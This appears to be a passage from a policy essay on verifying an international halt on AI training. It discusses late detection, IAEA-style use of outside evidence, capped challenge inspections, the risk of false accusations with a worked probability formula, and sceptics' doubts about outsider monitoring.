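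Late exposure is more useful against spyware than against violations of an AI training halt. Each infection is a separate harm to a person who can still sue, and the vendor may still be selling the product. WhatsApp won its case against NSO Group nearly six years after discovering the attacks, and the court could still order NSO to stop.

A halt on AI training is supposed to prevent a model from being built. If investigators find a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, their finding is, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use the model, which requires more invasive monitoring.

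Late discovery could still do some good. If the developer had kept the model in one place, the authorities could seize or isolate it before it spread. They could close the site, prevent a second, larger run, and punish the people responsible, which might deter others. They would also learn how the developer had evaded detection. Other governments might then tighten inspections, or decide that the halt had failed and resume training themselves.

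A halt can tolerate slower detection if its breakout time, the time a violator needs to complete a forbidden project, is longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could be quick under their agreement, because it lets countries keep their chips. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, so outsiders who took two years to notice would still be in time.

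### From an outside finding to an inspection

The IAEA already routinely uses evidence it did not collect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency judges each country's nuclear programme from what the state declares, what inspectors find, and all other information, including public sources and information that other states volunteer. Analysts compare these sources for contradictions.

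The agency collects public sources in a database that searches the web for nuclear-related keywords and takes in new material twice a day, including news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item. The results go into a roughly annual review of the country's programme.

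Outside information has led to inspections. IAEA inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003, six months after an Iranian opposition group had publicly named the site. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both cases, outside evidence gave the agency grounds to demand access, but it could not force a government to grant it.

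Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, covering patents, chip shipments, corporate disclosures and leaks. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or developer. She accepts that it would be incomplete, so a country's absence from it would prove little. It would be more useful for checking declarations, for example by comparing the chips a company reports with the shipments it has received.

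Public evidence is also easier for governments to cite than secret intelligence. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government knows of a violation but keeps quiet because its evidence would reveal a source or method. If a private group has published a satellite image of the site, the government can point to that instead.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, only a member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, though the Executive Council can also act on the technical body's analysis. A private researcher would therefore have to persuade one of them. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and both that country and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors. The version of the treaty at If Anyone Builds It has the same cap but lets a majority of the council raise it.

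Twenty visits are few for a country with hundreds of large data centres, so outside evidence could help inspectors choose which ones to visit. That evidence would also have to persuade the council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

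The host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. That would be enough time to stop a training run and wipe the logs, but probably not to remove thousands of chips, because officials could search any vehicle leaving the site.

The draft's confidential reporting channel and whistleblower protections also cover researchers, whereas the Pall Mall Code gives spyware investigators no such protection. But the draft doesn't require the technical body to acknowledge a report or explain why it took no action. A researcher who heard nothing would not know whether inspectors had cleared the site, the council had blocked a visit or nobody had read the report. Publishing the evidence might then be the only way to get an answer, but it would also warn the developer.

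### Where outsiders belong in a halt

Some writers treat outside evidence as one useful layer among several. Krawec argues that the IAEA's strength comes from overlapping methods, and Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification. If each method has a 30% chance of catching a breach and the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% with three methods and 88% with six.

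Combining methods only helps if they don't all fail for the same reason. A government that puts a project on a closed military base, staffs it with trusted officers and supplies it with untraced chips could keep insiders, satellite images and trade records from revealing it, so using all three might achieve little more than using one. The methods are more likely to be independent when the suspect is a private company, because a company has less control over its former staff, landlord and suppliers. Someone must also be able to act on what the outsiders find.

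Others worry about false accusations. An analyst may mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret one, or a rival may forge a log to halt a competitor's work. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could also abuse challenge inspections to enter a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

The damage depends on how often outsiders accuse the innocent. Call that rate f. The chance that an accusation is true is:

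pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If the chance of a violation (p) is 20%, the chance that a violation leads to an accusation (d) is 30%, and the chance of an accusation when there is no violation (f) is 5%, then 60% of accusations are true. That is enough to justify an inspection but not a penalty. If rivals planted enough false accusations to raise f to 20%, only 27% of accusations would be true, and a new one would deserve little attention.

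This objection is strong if accusations are easy to make, hard to check and harmful to the accused before they are checked. It is weaker if the technical body demands evidence that a second group can test, such as a location, serial numbers or a power estimate. Spyware laboratories have shown this is possible by re-examining each other's cases. A forged log that placed 20,000 chips in a small office building would quickly fail such a test, but a careful forgery about a real data centre might go undetected until inspectors arrived.

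The most sceptical view is that outside evidence cannot give rivals enough confidence unless they also have access to the data centres or trustworthy hardware inside them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that countries will not trust each other to enforce an agreement on themselves. MIRI's *Summary* therefore relies on inspections, records of chip use and secure chips, and mentions whistleblowers only as an addition. Scher and Thiergart allow for governments spending billions of dollars to evade the checks.

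Satellites can't tell permitted work from forbidden work, and Harack and colleagues add that it is harder to show that something doesn't exist than to show that it does. Inspectors can still put an upper limit on the size of any hidden project, because the supply of chips is finite. The more chips a country can account for, the smaller such a project must be. This method requires declarations and access, which outsiders don't have.

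The sceptics are right if governments will tolerate very little doubt, and history suggests that how much they tolerate depends on the stakes. Harack and colleagues note that states verified every nuclear arms agreement before 1987 with their own satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. States also accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the major powers did not think secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union then violated it on a huge scale. If governments believed that one forbidden model could give a rival a decisive advantage, they would probably demand more verification than in either case.

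They would also have to accept the access they demanded of others. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from the science of detecting explosions. Each side also had to consider that inspectors might spy. The two governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Data centres present a similar difficulty, because an inspector checking for forbidden training may also learn how a company trains its models or which sites serve the military. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the operator has complied, but he considers it unproven that they could withstand a hostile state.

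For a voluntary pause by one company, where a breach would mainly damage its reputation, a 30% chance of detecting a breach may be worth having. For a halt between the United States and China, present evidence favours the sceptics. Outsiders would have trouble finding a small or well-hidden training run, and might well find a large one only after it had finished.
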